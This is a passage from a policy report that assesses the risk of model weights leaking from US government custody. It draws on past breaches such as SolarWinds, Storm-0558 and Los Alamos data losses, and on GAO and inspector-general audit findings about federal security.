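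Even if all of these victims had been breached through Orion, they would make up only about 0.6% of the 18,000. That percentage is a poor measure of the risk to a custodian of model weights, because the attackers chose their victims by value. A laboratory with a leading model on a connected network would probably have been among their top targets.

### Who found the backdoor

FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered the breach. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's login, and they traced the intrusion to their Orion server. On 8 December 2020 FireEye announced that a state had stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences. Five days later it publicly described the backdoor, about nine months after the first tampered update and nearly two years after the earliest date for the break-in at SolarWinds.

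Homeland Security's detection system, EINSTEIN, had missed the SolarWinds backdoor. EINSTEIN monitored traffic between civilian agencies and the internet, mainly for signatures of known attacks. The backdoor was new and its operators used fresh servers, so EINSTEIN had no signature to match until FireEye supplied one. The same limit would apply to detecting a new method of stealing weights.

The Justice Department came close to discovering the intrusion. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that the department had noticed strange traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial copy of Orion. It called in Mandiant, which FireEye owned, and investigators also contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers found no flaw in their code. The inquiry petered out in July, and a month later the department bought Orion. The investigators seem to have looked for a mistake in the program when they should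 have looked for sabotage.

The government responded quickly once the backdoor was public. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, CISA issued an emergency directive to agencies on 13 December, the day FireEye disclosed the backdoor. Three days later the White House activated a group to coordinate the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with support from the NSA.

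The agencies later told GAO that working with private companies had made the response more efficient, and that a central forum had improved coordination. But sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult, and investigators could collect only limited evidence because some agencies had preserved much less data than others. Poor records would be especially damaging after a theft of weights, because an agency that has deleted its old logs might find a backdoor but be unable to tell whether the intruder took the weights.

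Managing supplier risk was also a known weakness. In the same month as the discovery, GAO reported on how 23 agencies handled this risk. It made 145 recommendations to them in a version of the report that it did not publish in full.

The GAO review of SolarWinds also covered a second campaign, which Microsoft disclosed in March 2021 and the White House blamed on hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email software, on servers that customers ran themselves, and left behind programs that kept working after the customers had installed the patch. Like the SharePoint flaws that attackers used to reach the nuclear security agency in 2025, these were mistakes in the supplier's product, not the result of tampering. Customers can patch such mistakes once the supplier discloses them, whereas in the SolarWinds case the customers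 who installed updates promptly received the backdoor.

### A key to almost any mailbox

The main source on Storm-0558 is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. Microsoft cooperated fully with the Board.

When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token. The email service then accepts the token in place of the password if it carries a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret signing key can produce. Anyone who steals the key can therefore forge tokens in other people's names.

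Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft still replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after this work contributed to a large cloud outage in 2021. It had no automatic warning that a key was too old.

Storm-0558's consumer key should not have given it access to government mailboxes. But Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that distinguished between them, so Exchange Online, its cloud email service, accepted tokens signed with either kind. This flaw let Storm-0558 use the key to access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

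The group used this access sparingly. It read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft thought the group had limited itself to reduce the chance of detection, and the Cyber Safety Review Board believed the group had also put urgent, valuable targets first. The intrusion took place shortly before the US secretary of state was due to visit Beijing.

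Multi-factor login is no defence here, because a forged token bypasses the login altogether.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department had paid for Microsoft's premium logging, which included a record of each time a program opened a message. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries in that record. They saw the first anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the rule produced several alerts the next day. The activity could have been considered normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft.

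Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device. Microsoft took ten days to realise that they were forging tokens. After cancelling the key, it saw the group turn to phishing, a sign that the forgeries had stopped working.

Few if any of the other victims had the same logs. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June, and could not examine earlier activity because Microsoft had never collected the detailed records for customers without the premium licence. CISA later re-created the email theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in those records, so any customer who had bought the logs and had staff with time to study them could have found the evidence.

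### What remains unknown about the key

Nobody outside Storm-0558 seems to know how or when the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was created and the use of a quantum computer to break the encryption. In September 2023 it said the probable explanation was that a crash in April 2021 had left a copy of the key in a diagnostic file, an employee had moved the file to a less protected network, and Storm-0558 had reached it through an engineer's account.

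Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a diagnostic file containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It still considered an accident of this kind the leading explanation.

Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, using the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had just bought, and searched for documents about identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence that the group took the key then, and it did not have the logs to settle the matter. No one has established whether the group took other keys as well.

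The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its best evidence was the comparison with other companies. After Chinese hackers breached Google in 2009, for example, Google reworked its identity system. For many types of token, it kept a database of every one it issued, so a forgery would match no entry. Google has also linked Storm-0558 to the 2009 attack. Large cloud companies therefore had more than a decade's warning that capable states wanted their signing keys.

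Microsoft has since done significant work on its basic security, according to Joyce (2024) in *Cyber Safety Review Board*. Robert Joyce sat on the Board and had run the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, so he was well placed to judge, though he wrote only days after the review came out. The Board was less reassured. In January 2024 Microsoft had disclosed that another group had entered its corporate email, and two months later it added that the intruders had also reached some of its source code. The US government had already tied that group to the Russian agency behind SolarWinds.

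### Detection and duration

| | SolarWinds | Storm-0558 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the weak point | SolarWinds, in its build system | Microsoft, in its signing key and its token checks |
| Who detected it | FireEye, a private victim | The State Department, a government victim |
| Time before detection | About nine months from the first tampered update | About a month from the first known access to email |
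| Time since the supplier's own loss | Up to 23 months | Unknown, possibly two years or more |
| Known effect on classified systems | None | None |

The one-month figure for Storm-0558 is a minimum, because Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun before the published date of 15 May. The last row of the table relies on the victims' own statements. The Justice Department said in January 2021 that it had no indication that classified systems were affected, and the Energy Department said that the SolarWinds malware had reached only its business networks. A State Department spokesman said in September 2023 that the stolen emails were all unclassified.

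In both cases a customer alerted the supplier, and most of the other victims learned of the intrusion because one victim had been unusually watchful. The State Department was the first of the 22 organisations that Storm-0558 entered to notice anything. A state with a key like the one Storm-0558 used might use it only once, against the single server that held the model weights, and then there would be no other victims to raise the alarm. The detection lags in these two cases may therefore underestimate how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed.

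### Treasury, the end of the Review Board and Cloud One

In December 2024 intruders broke into US Treasury computers using a stolen key belonging to BeyondTrust, whose cloud service let technicians work on Treasury employees' computers remotely. The key let the intruders override the service's protections and open those computers themselves. The Treasury told Congress that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but China denied it. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that the group had reached more than 400 computers and over 3,000 files, but not the department's email or classified systems. This incident was separate from the November 2026 attack on the Treasury's financial crimes unit.

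BeyondTrust detected the intrusion itself and warned the Treasury on 8 December, within about a week of first noticing unusual activity. Suppliers can therefore detect such thefts, but a week was long enough for the group to take documents.

The Cyber Safety Review Board never examined the case. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. Most of what outsiders know about Microsoft's lost key comes from the Board's questions, including that Microsoft had no evidence for its first explanation.

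Much less information is available about the latest case, which involves Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, and runs scores of applications, including one that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters story of 27 November, reported that hackers had breached the platform and that staff had found the intrusion during an upgrade in the previous month or so. One source told Reuters that the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane.

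The control plane is the software that administrators use to create, change and switch off the machines in a cloud and to decide who may use them. Anyone who controls it might be able to copy a machine's disk without breaking into the machine.

A day later the Associated Press published a less alarming account, which ABC News carried as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). It relied on one anonymous person, who called the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any classified or mission-critical systems, and dated it to early 2026. If that date and the Reuters account of the discovery are both right, the hackers had been in the system for six to eleven months before anyone noticed.

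The response Reuters described is hard to reconcile with calling the breach a "minor nuisance". The Air Force paused the transfer of applications to Cloud One and blocked updates to those already there, some users lost their administrator rights, and investigators called in Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force. These steps may have been precautions, and The Straits Times noted that Reuters could not establish whether the hackers took any data. The platform's leaders had written in 2023 of a "100% success rate" in repelling attacks, but this breach should count as an intrusion into a vendor-run government cloud, with any data loss unknown.

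Leidos has been the prime contractor for Cloud One since 2025 and is also CoreWeave's partner in the planned AI cloud for US intelligence. Nobody has publicly blamed Leidos for the breach, which may have begun with a flaw in another company's software. The AI cloud would also sit in data centres with much stricter accreditation. Still, the overlap shows how few companies do this work, and how one contractor's staff and practices could affect several government systems.

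### Weights in a vendor's cloud

An agency that keeps model weights in a vendor's cloud depends on secrets that the vendor holds. Even if the agency vets its own staff and requires smart cards at every login, the weights can be stolen if the vendor loses control of a signing key or an intruder reaches the cloud's control plane. Accreditation of the agency's own system may not cover the vendor's keys or control plane. An estimate of the chance of a leak therefore has to account for the vendor's failures as well as the agency's.

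The agency may also be unable to detect a theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies give customers, at no extra charge, logs of all access to their business data, including access by the company itself, and keep them for at least six months. Such logs would be quite easy to interpret for a weights file because, unlike with email, hardly anyone has a reason to read the whole file except to load the model onto a machine. An alert on any other full read should produce few false alarms, but it would work only if the vendor supplies the log and an intruder in the control plane cannot disable it.

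A government copy adds less risk than it seems to, however, if the same cloud company also hosts the developer's own copy, because some failures would expose both. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's copy has a 5% chance of leaking in a year and the government's has a 2% chance. If the two risks are independent, the government copy raises the chance of at least one leak by 1.9 percentage points. If half of the government's 2% comes from failures that would also expose the developer's copy, it adds only about one point. Such overlap is realistic, since Microsoft has hosted OpenAI's models for the public and reportedly for US intelligence as well. The overlap would be smaller for the most secret clouds, which the large vendors keep separate from their commercial ones.

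None of these cases involved the theft of anything close to a terabyte of data. Storm-0558 used its key to open mailboxes, and although the key could also have opened some other Microsoft applications, it might not have given access to a server holding model weights. The cases are good evidence that states attack the suppliers of government systems and often succeed, but weaker evidence of how often such an attack would let them steal a very large file.

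### Machines with no connection

These breaches are much weaker evidence about a machine like Venado, if it is as isolated as Vox described. The SolarWinds backdoor had to contact its operators over the internet before they could do anything with it. Wales wrote to Senator Wyden in June 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised it, and that CISA had seen this happen on some victims' networks. He added that not every agency could operate with such a firewall. A forged Microsoft token or a stolen BeyondTrust key is also useless against a machine the attacker cannot reach. Counting these cases in a leak rate for air-gapped systems would make the rate too high.

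An air-gapped machine still depends on suppliers for updates, which someone usually brings in on a disc or drive. A tampered update would arrive with a valid signature, as Orion's did. A backdoor in the update could then damage the machine or weaken its protections, but it could not get the weights out without help. A technician who carries drives both in and out could provide that help, knowingly or not. A laboratory can make this much harder by never letting drives out once they have been brought in.

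## Security lapses at the Department of Energy's national laboratories

Los Alamos has struggled for decades to keep track of drives and disks. It is one of three weapons laboratories among the Department of Energy's (DOE's) 17 national laboratories. The government owns these three sites and the secrets in them, but contractors run them and employ nearly everyone who works there. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) counted more than 120,000 contractor staff and about 13,000 federal employees across the department.

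Los Alamos also runs OpenAI's o3 on a classified network, so its security record is the closest available evidence about a site known to hold model weights. *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), a Los Alamos newsletter item of 11 June, still described the move to that network as a future step, which suggests that the weights spent some weeks on a less protected one.

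At least four people at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb during the Second World War: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Fuchs confessed only in 1950, and historians did not publicly identify Seborer until 2019.

### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs nuclear weapons. In the 1990s he moved weapons files from the secure part of the laboratory's computer system to an unsecured part accessible from outside, then copied them onto ten portable tapes. The files included programs used to design nuclear weapons and the data needed to run them. In *Statement for the Record*, Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh (2000) put the total at the equivalent of 400,000 pages. They said the copying took nearly 40 hours over 70 days, and that Lee had to override controls meant to stop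 files from being moved by accident.

At three kilobytes a page, that is a little over a gigabyte. The 500-gigabyte version of a trillion-weight model is about 400 times larger, but someone can now copy it to a fast portable drive in less than an hour.

In 1999, about five years after Lee made most of the tapes, the FBI discovered the copying while investigating a suspicion that he had given China the design of an American warhead. Prosecutors never charged him with that. The Attorney General's Review Team concluded that the FBI had mishandled the investigation and that DOE staff had seriously misled the bureau at the start.

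In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. A Los Alamos weapons expert testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. Defence experts replied that much of the material was already public, although they had not examined the tapes. The FBI's lead agent then had to correct false testimony he had given about Lee's conduct.

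*Transcript of Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000) records that on 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count of keeping a tape without permission, and that the government dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, then apologised to him for the "unfair manner" in which the government had held him, mostly in solitary confinement. Reno and Freeh maintained that they could have proved every count, but said they had accepted the plea because a trial would have exposed nuclear secrets and because they needed Lee's help to find the tapes.

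The collapse of the charges casts doubt on the government's account of Lee's motives, but not on the copying, which Parker himself said nobody had ever really disputed. Seven tapes were missing, and just before the plea Lee revealed that he had made further copies. He said he had thrown the tapes away, and the FBI dug through the local landfill without finding them. Nobody has shown that they reached another country. The case still counts as a leak because the laboratory lost control of the tapes and never recovered them.

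### A warning and two missing hard drives

While the FBI was investigating Lee, President Clinton asked a panel of outside advisers to review security at the weapons laboratories. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) reported in June that DOE had "the worst security record on secrecy" its members had ever encountered. The fences and guards were good, and some of the laboratories' physical security technology was among the most advanced in the world, but computer security, staff vetting and the detection of spies were weak. Reviews had found the same problems for more than 25 years, but the department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, and officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave.

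The Board was more cautious about actual losses. It found that most allegations of espionage at the laboratories rested on plausible inference rather than proof, and that the damage might be impossible to know. It also criticised politicians for exaggerating. Its findings are strong evidence of weak security, but they do not show how many thefts occurred. That autumn Congress created NNSA as a separately organised agency inside the department to give the weapons laboratories clearer management.

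On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to secure two hard drives in an X Division vault and found them missing. The drives, each about the size of a pack of cards, had to be portable because they belonged to a team that disarms nuclear devices in an emergency. They held information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. On 16 June searchers found them behind a photocopier, inside the division's secure area but outside the vault.

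*Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) is an independent review written by two former members of Congress for President Clinton and the energy secretary. It concluded that the drives had been missing for at least six weeks and possibly since January. The laboratory's rules required staff to report the loss within eight hours, but senior managers did not hear of it until 1 June.

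The FBI closed its investigation after seven months without learning who was responsible. According to IT World Canada, it found no evidence of espionage or that anyone had compromised the information. This is only mildly reassuring, because a drive can be copied without leaving a trace on it. According to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000), laboratory director John Browne acknowledged that one of the 26 people with unrestricted access to the vault could have taken the drives home and copied them, but said that new controls had made copying them on site impossible. The case is best counted as a possible leak.

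Baker and Hamilton thought the drives needed more protection than their classification required, because they held so much information in such a small object. Each document on them was correctly marked Secret, but the whole collection was far more dangerous than any one document. They recommended encrypting such collections, recording who took items from a vault, and putting bar codes on disks. The same argument applies to a weights file, whose individual numbers are meaningless on their own. Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000) reported that Warren Rudman, who chaired the 1999 panel, said the incident showed how little of the panel's advice the department had followed.

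### The disks that never existed

The next crisis, at Los Alamos, was caused by a problem with bar codes. In December 2003 the laboratory could not account for ten disks, and the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work* reported that the laboratory had suspended some operations to retrain staff. In July 2004 two more classified disks seemed to be missing, and a laser partly blinded a student. Laboratory officials said that employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to hide what happened. On 16 July the director suspended almost all work at the laboratory.

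Most low-risk work resumed within about a month, but many activities involving nuclear materials or classified disks did not restart until the winter. The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, and NNSA put it at no more than $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) found that neither figure was accurate, because nobody had recorded how much time staff spent on the shutdown.

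In January 2005 the department admitted that the two disks had never existed, according to AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks that triggered Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005). Staff had entered bar codes for them in the inventory without making the disks, and the FBI reached the same conclusion in a separate investigation. CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed* reported that the department still cut the University of California's annual fee for running the laboratory to $2.9 million, from a possible $8.7 million.

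The case should not count as a leak, but it does show the limits of using an inventory to detect one. If the inventory lists disks that do not exist, staff may stop taking discrepancies seriously. An extra copy made by a thief will also not appear in the inventory, because it will have no bar code.

The shutdown also led to a useful reform. By March 2005 the laboratory had destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 to 20 central vaults, where a few specialists looked after them. RAND similarly recommends keeping few copies of model weights and watching them closely.

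### Classified files in a contractor's home

On 17 October 2006, police in Los Alamos were called to a home in what turned out to be a drug case and found a flash drive containing classified documents, along with several hundred printed pages. The person who took them had worked for a subcontractor, scanning old weapons documents in a vault. DOE's inspector general, Friedman, traced how the files could have got out in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

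The classified computers in the vault had working USB ports and stood in unlocked racks. Co-workers were used to seeing the employee near the racks, because an administrator had let the scanning staff restart the machines. The employee also had permission to use a classified printer, which the job did not require, and the room was so noisy that nobody would have heard it running. The laboratory had bought locking racks after an incident in 2002, but decided it did not need to lock computers already inside vaults. Locked racks would probably have prevented the employee from copying data to the flash drive.

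After the Lee case, the energy secretary ordered the laboratories to make this kind of copying physically impossible. The order never became department-wide policy. Seven years later, Los Alamos still had open ports in many of its more than 2,700 classified work areas, which showed that Browne had been far too confident in the assurance he gave in 2000.

The people who should have noticed were often checking their own work, because many of the systems' security officers also administered the same computers. When about 80% of the laboratory's organisations had answered a survey, 62% of the people they had identified were in a position to supervise themselves. NNSA's local office had the equivalent of one and a half employees to review the contractor's systems, and they had no time to visit them. An independent inspection might have prevented the loss, but inspectors, who normally came every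 two years, had not completed a review for about four. The delay was partly due to the 2004 shutdown, which was a response to an earlier loss that turned out to be imaginary.

Friedman put most of the blame on the employee, who had apparently ignored security training on purpose. The employee later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. There is no public evidence that the files went any further, but they had left the laboratory's control, so this was a leak. An employee could plausibly steal model weights the same way, by plugging a flash drive into a computer in an unlocked rack.

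### Attacks over the internet

Outsiders have repeatedly targeted the department's unclassified systems. Reuters reported in January 2023 that Cold River, a Russian hacking group, had tried the previous summer to steal passwords from scientists at Brookhaven, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, the only one of the three laboratories that designs weapons. The group built a fake login page for each laboratory and emailed the scientists. Reuters could not establish whether any attempt succeeded.

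In November 2023 a group called SiegedSec published personal data from Idaho National Laboratory, which works mainly on nuclear energy. The data covered about 45,000 current and former employees and their relatives, and included Social Security numbers and bank details. SiegedSec took it from a human resources system run by an outside cloud vendor, and the laboratory said the group had not reached its own network. SiegedSec offered to remove the data if the laboratory researched how to create real-life catgirls, so it was probably not working for a spy service. But once the files were public, any spy service could use them in the same way as the records stolen from OPM.

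The intrusion closest to the weapons programme began on 18 July 2025, when attackers targeted the department and NNSA through a newly discovered flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The flaw affected only servers that customers ran themselves. The department said it mostly used Microsoft's cloud version and that the attack had affected "a very small number of systems". Bloomberg reported that the attackers were not known to have taken sensitive or classified information. Microsoft said Chinese groups were exploiting the flaw. In October the trade publication CSO, citing an unnamed source, reported that foreign hackers had also used SharePoint flaws to enter the Kansas City plant that makes non-nuclear parts for weapons.

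None of these incidents is known to have reached a classified network.

### The insider-threat programme

A 2011 presidential order required every agency that handles classified information to have a programme to detect employees and contractors who might misuse their access, and a national task force drew up 26 minimum standards for these programmes. DOE set up its programme in 2014. More than eight years later, GAO found that the department had not fully met seven of the standards.

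The most serious gap for model weights was in user activity monitoring. The department did not monitor users on all its classified networks, although the standards required it to. Officials had not counted its stand-alone networks, so they could not say how large the gap was. The CIA's DevLAN also lacked this monitoring when Schulte copied its files.

Outside reviewers had made about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015, with limited effect. NASA, which the department had paid for technical help, ended its work early because the department had made so little progress. The programme also stopped producing annual reports after 2017, when it recorded about 250 security incidents involving insiders and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were accidents, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system. Accidentally sending a weights file over an unclassified system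 could be as damaging as a theft if an outsider already had access to that system.

The department has since done much of what GAO asked. It resumed annual reports, and in December 2024 it issued a new order that put the programme's analysts under a single senior official and specified contractors' duties. By spring 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. It judged that the department had partly addressed the other two, which concerned tracking reviewers' findings and assessing resources.

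This is real progress, but much of it is in written policy. GAO closed four of the five because the new order required the right practices, which does not prove that every site now follows them. None of the seven recommendations was specifically to monitor every classified network. Venado's network may well be monitored, since a supercomputer shared by three laboratories is hard to overlook, but a small stand-alone system with a spare copy of the weights would be much easier to miss.

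The inspector general's recent work covers a wider range of problems:

- **Secure rooms.** The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Management Concerns* (2025) found that rooms for highly classified intelligence at the department's headquarters did not comply with the intelligence agencies' rules.
- **Foreign ties.** The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) found uneven enforcement of an order that bars staff from foreign governments' recruitment schemes.
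- **Unclassified computers.** The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) covered the department and NNSA. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, they had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, leaving 44 open. The next year's review, by the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026), also kept its findings open until the department had fixed all the weaknesses it described.
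- **AI.** In December 2025 the inspector general warned that the department had no common framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported.

The warning about AI is most relevant to model weights, because without common rules each site may decide for itself how to protect them. The other findings are weaker evidence about Los Alamos, because they concern rooms in Washington, rather than vaults in New Mexico, and unclassified computers, which should not hold the weights of a model meant for weapons work. The controls that failed in 2006 were those on removable media in the laboratories' classified systems, and no recent public audit appears to have rechecked them.

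### Who is responsible, and who speaks up

After the hard drives disappeared in 2000, Baker and Hamilton could not find anyone who clearly accepted responsibility for protecting them. Some department officials thought it was the laboratory's job, while the laboratory's managers thought it was essentially the department's. The laboratory's security staff believed the emergency team was exempt from their normal oversight. The contract made the University of California responsible, but the former chair of the university's advisory committee on the laboratories did not know that.

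Changing contractors did not solve the problem. The company that took over Los Alamos in June 2006 inherited weak computer security, which it listed as a "preexisting condition" that it could not afford to fix quickly, and the weaknesses remained. In 2023 GAO was still asking the department to state contractors' duties clearly, and found no dedicated funding in the department's budget for the weapons sites' share of the insider-threat programme.

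Financial penalties have also been small. The university lost $5.8 million in fees over the 2004 affair, less than 5% of the laboratory's own estimate of the shutdown's cost, and NNSA decided to reimburse almost all of that cost. A developer that supplies model weights adds another party to this arrangement. Unless the contract assigns responsibility for holding the encryption keys and reviewing the access logs, each party could assume that another is doing it.

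The reviews disagreed about why laboratory staff broke rules. The 1999 panel blamed arrogance and a disregard for authority, which points towards stricter enforcement. Baker and Hamilton put more emphasis on fear. They wrote that good science needs open debate and shared information, while secrecy requires giving each person as little information as possible, and they thought the laboratories had usually managed this tension well. But after the Lee case, scientists worried that they could be prosecuted for an honest mistake, and new rules sometimes made their work very difficult. For example, some could not run programs that took longer than the time between toilet breaks. Baker and Hamilton wanted the department to drop its "zero tolerance" policy so that people would report mistakes.

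Their explanation fits the delayed report in 2000 and the attempted cover-up in 2004, although they did not interview the people suspected of involvement with the drives. Arrogance probably played a part too, since some staff told them that a three-week delay had been within the rules. The conflict should be milder for model weights than for weapons codes, because most scientists never need to open the weights file. Fear of reporting would still be a problem, so an administrator who finds an unexplained copy of the weights needs to be able to report it that day without risking their career.

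### The laboratories' record since 2006

In the laboratories' defence, no confirmed theft of nuclear weapons data from them since 2006 has become public, although they employ thousands of people with clearances and are obvious targets for foreign spies. Over the same period, the NSA and the CIA each lost large collections of secret files.

In the best-known espionage case of these years, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1988, offered to help Venezuela develop nuclear weapons and gave classified information to an undercover FBI agent. In 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. No foreign government received the material, but the case shows that people who leave a laboratory can take secrets with them in memory, although nobody could memorise a model's weights.

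Some of the reforms probably helped. Moving disks into a few staffed vaults reduced the number of places where a disk could go missing. After the 2006 case, Los Alamos said it had secured virtually all its vulnerable USB ports and collected its flash drives, although Friedman did not have time to verify this. Keeping classified networks separate also seems to have kept out the attackers who reached the department's business systems in 2020 and 2025.

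The small number of known thefts is weak evidence of security if the laboratories would not notice one. The FBI found Lee's copies while investigating suspected espionage that it never proved, a wildfire prompted the check that exposed the missing drives, and local police found the classified files in 2006 during a drug case. The laboratory's routine controls did not raise the alarm in any of these cases. Better monitoring should have made detection more likely since then, but as recently as 2023 the department could not say how many of its classified networks lacked it.

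## What auditors have found: GAO and the inspectors general

GAO found the unmonitored networks at the Department of Energy in an ordinary audit. Auditors examine almost every federal agency this way. Their work is the broadest evidence of how well the US government protects its computers, but most of what they publish covers unclassified systems, which should hold few advanced model weights.

### Who checks federal security

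GAO often compares many agencies at once, while an inspector general usually covers a single agency. They can recommend changes but can't order them.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires each agency to run a security programme and its inspector general, or an outside auditor, to evaluate the programme every year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees the process and develops the evaluation questions with CIGIE, the inspectors general's council. The questions for fiscal year 2025 are in their *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). A US fiscal year ends in September of the year it is named after.

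Auditors assign a level to how well an agency performs each of five functions: identifying its risks, protecting its systems, detecting intruders, responding to them and recovering afterwards.

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1: Ad hoc | The agency has no formal policies and reacts to problems as they arise |
| 2: Defined | It has written policies but does not follow them consistently |
| 3: Consistently implemented | It follows its policies but does not properly measure whether they work |
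| 4: Managed and measurable | It measures the results and makes changes |
| 5: Optimised | It also updates its policies regularly as threats and technology change |

OMB considers Level 4 or 5 effective, but inspectors general can make exceptions. In fiscal year 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Education Department both scored Level 3 on all five functions, but only the EPA received an overall rating of effective, according to GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024). GAO had asked OMB in March 2022 for a more precise overall rating, but OMB thought the existing one was good enough.

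These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which are based on which attackers a system can stop. A FISMA Level 4 rating means that an agency manages its security well, but the agency might still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### Ratings, incidents and repairs

GAO put information security on its list of high-risk government activities in 1997 and has kept it there since. It added critical infrastructure to the entry in 2003 and personal privacy in 2015. The listing shows that the problem has persisted, but not whether it has got better or worse.

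The yearly ratings are more informative. They cover the 23 largest civilian agencies.

| Fiscal year | Agencies rated effective, out of 23 | Security incidents reported by federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 to 7 | 35,277 |
| 2018 | 5 to 7 | 31,107 |
| 2019 | 5 to 7 | 28,581 |
| 2020 | 7 | 30,819 |
| 2021 | 5 | 32,543 |
| 2022 | 8 | 30,659 |
| 2023 | About 8 | 32,211 |

The entries for 2017 to 2019 reflect the 22% to 30% range GAO reported for those years. The 2023 entry is an estimate based on a trend study by CIGIE (2024). According to MeriTalk, the study found that the share of major agencies rated effective was only about four percent higher than in 2020. Small agencies did much better.

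The ratings for 2025 are also mixed. *Evaluation of NASA's Information Security Program* (2025), from NASA's office of inspector general (OIG), put the agency at Level 3, short of effective. SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* found that the Small Business Administration had written policies but did not follow them consistently. EPA OIG put the EPA at Level 4 but found deficiencies in data loss prevention, the controls meant to stop files from leaving a network. An agency can therefore rate well overall and still be weak in the controls that matter most for model weights.

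The incident counts are a poor guide to danger. They include lost equipment and employees breaking rules as well as break-ins, and only three of the 30,659 incidents in fiscal year 2022 were "major" by OMB's definition. Agencies reported only 1,724 more incidents in fiscal year 2021, when the SolarWinds intrusions were discovered, than in the year before. The size of the latest change is also unclear. OMB reported a 9.9% rise in 2023 (Livesay, 2024, *OMB details increase in agency cyber incidents in fiscal 2023 FISMA report*), but it used a lower figure for 2022 than GAO had published. Using GAO's figure, the rise was 5%.

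Agencies act on much of what auditors tell them. GAO has made 4,310 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and 515 were still open in August 2025. A larger share of the recommendations in public reports remained open. According to GAO, 567 of those 1,610 were open in May 2024. The larger count presumably includes restricted reports, which often list technical flaws in particular systems. If so, agencies have closed nearly all of the recommendations in restricted reports but left about a third of the public ones open.

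The Department of Veterans Affairs shows a similar pattern. GAO records that the department reported fixing 379 of 442 flaws in particular systems by July 2025, but had completed only 20 of 55 actions to improve its overall security programme. If an auditor found an open USB port on a server holding model weights, the agency would probably close it quickly but take longer to fix the management problems that had left it open.

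### Classified systems and the intelligence agencies

A government copy used for intelligence or weapons research would normally be on a national security system, a legal category that covers systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or to hold classified information. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) does not apply to these systems, though it encourages agencies to draw on its guidance. The systems are also exempt from CISA's binding directives, which order civilian agencies to fix particular weaknesses. The defence secretary and the director of the NSA jointly oversee the protection of classified information on computer networks.

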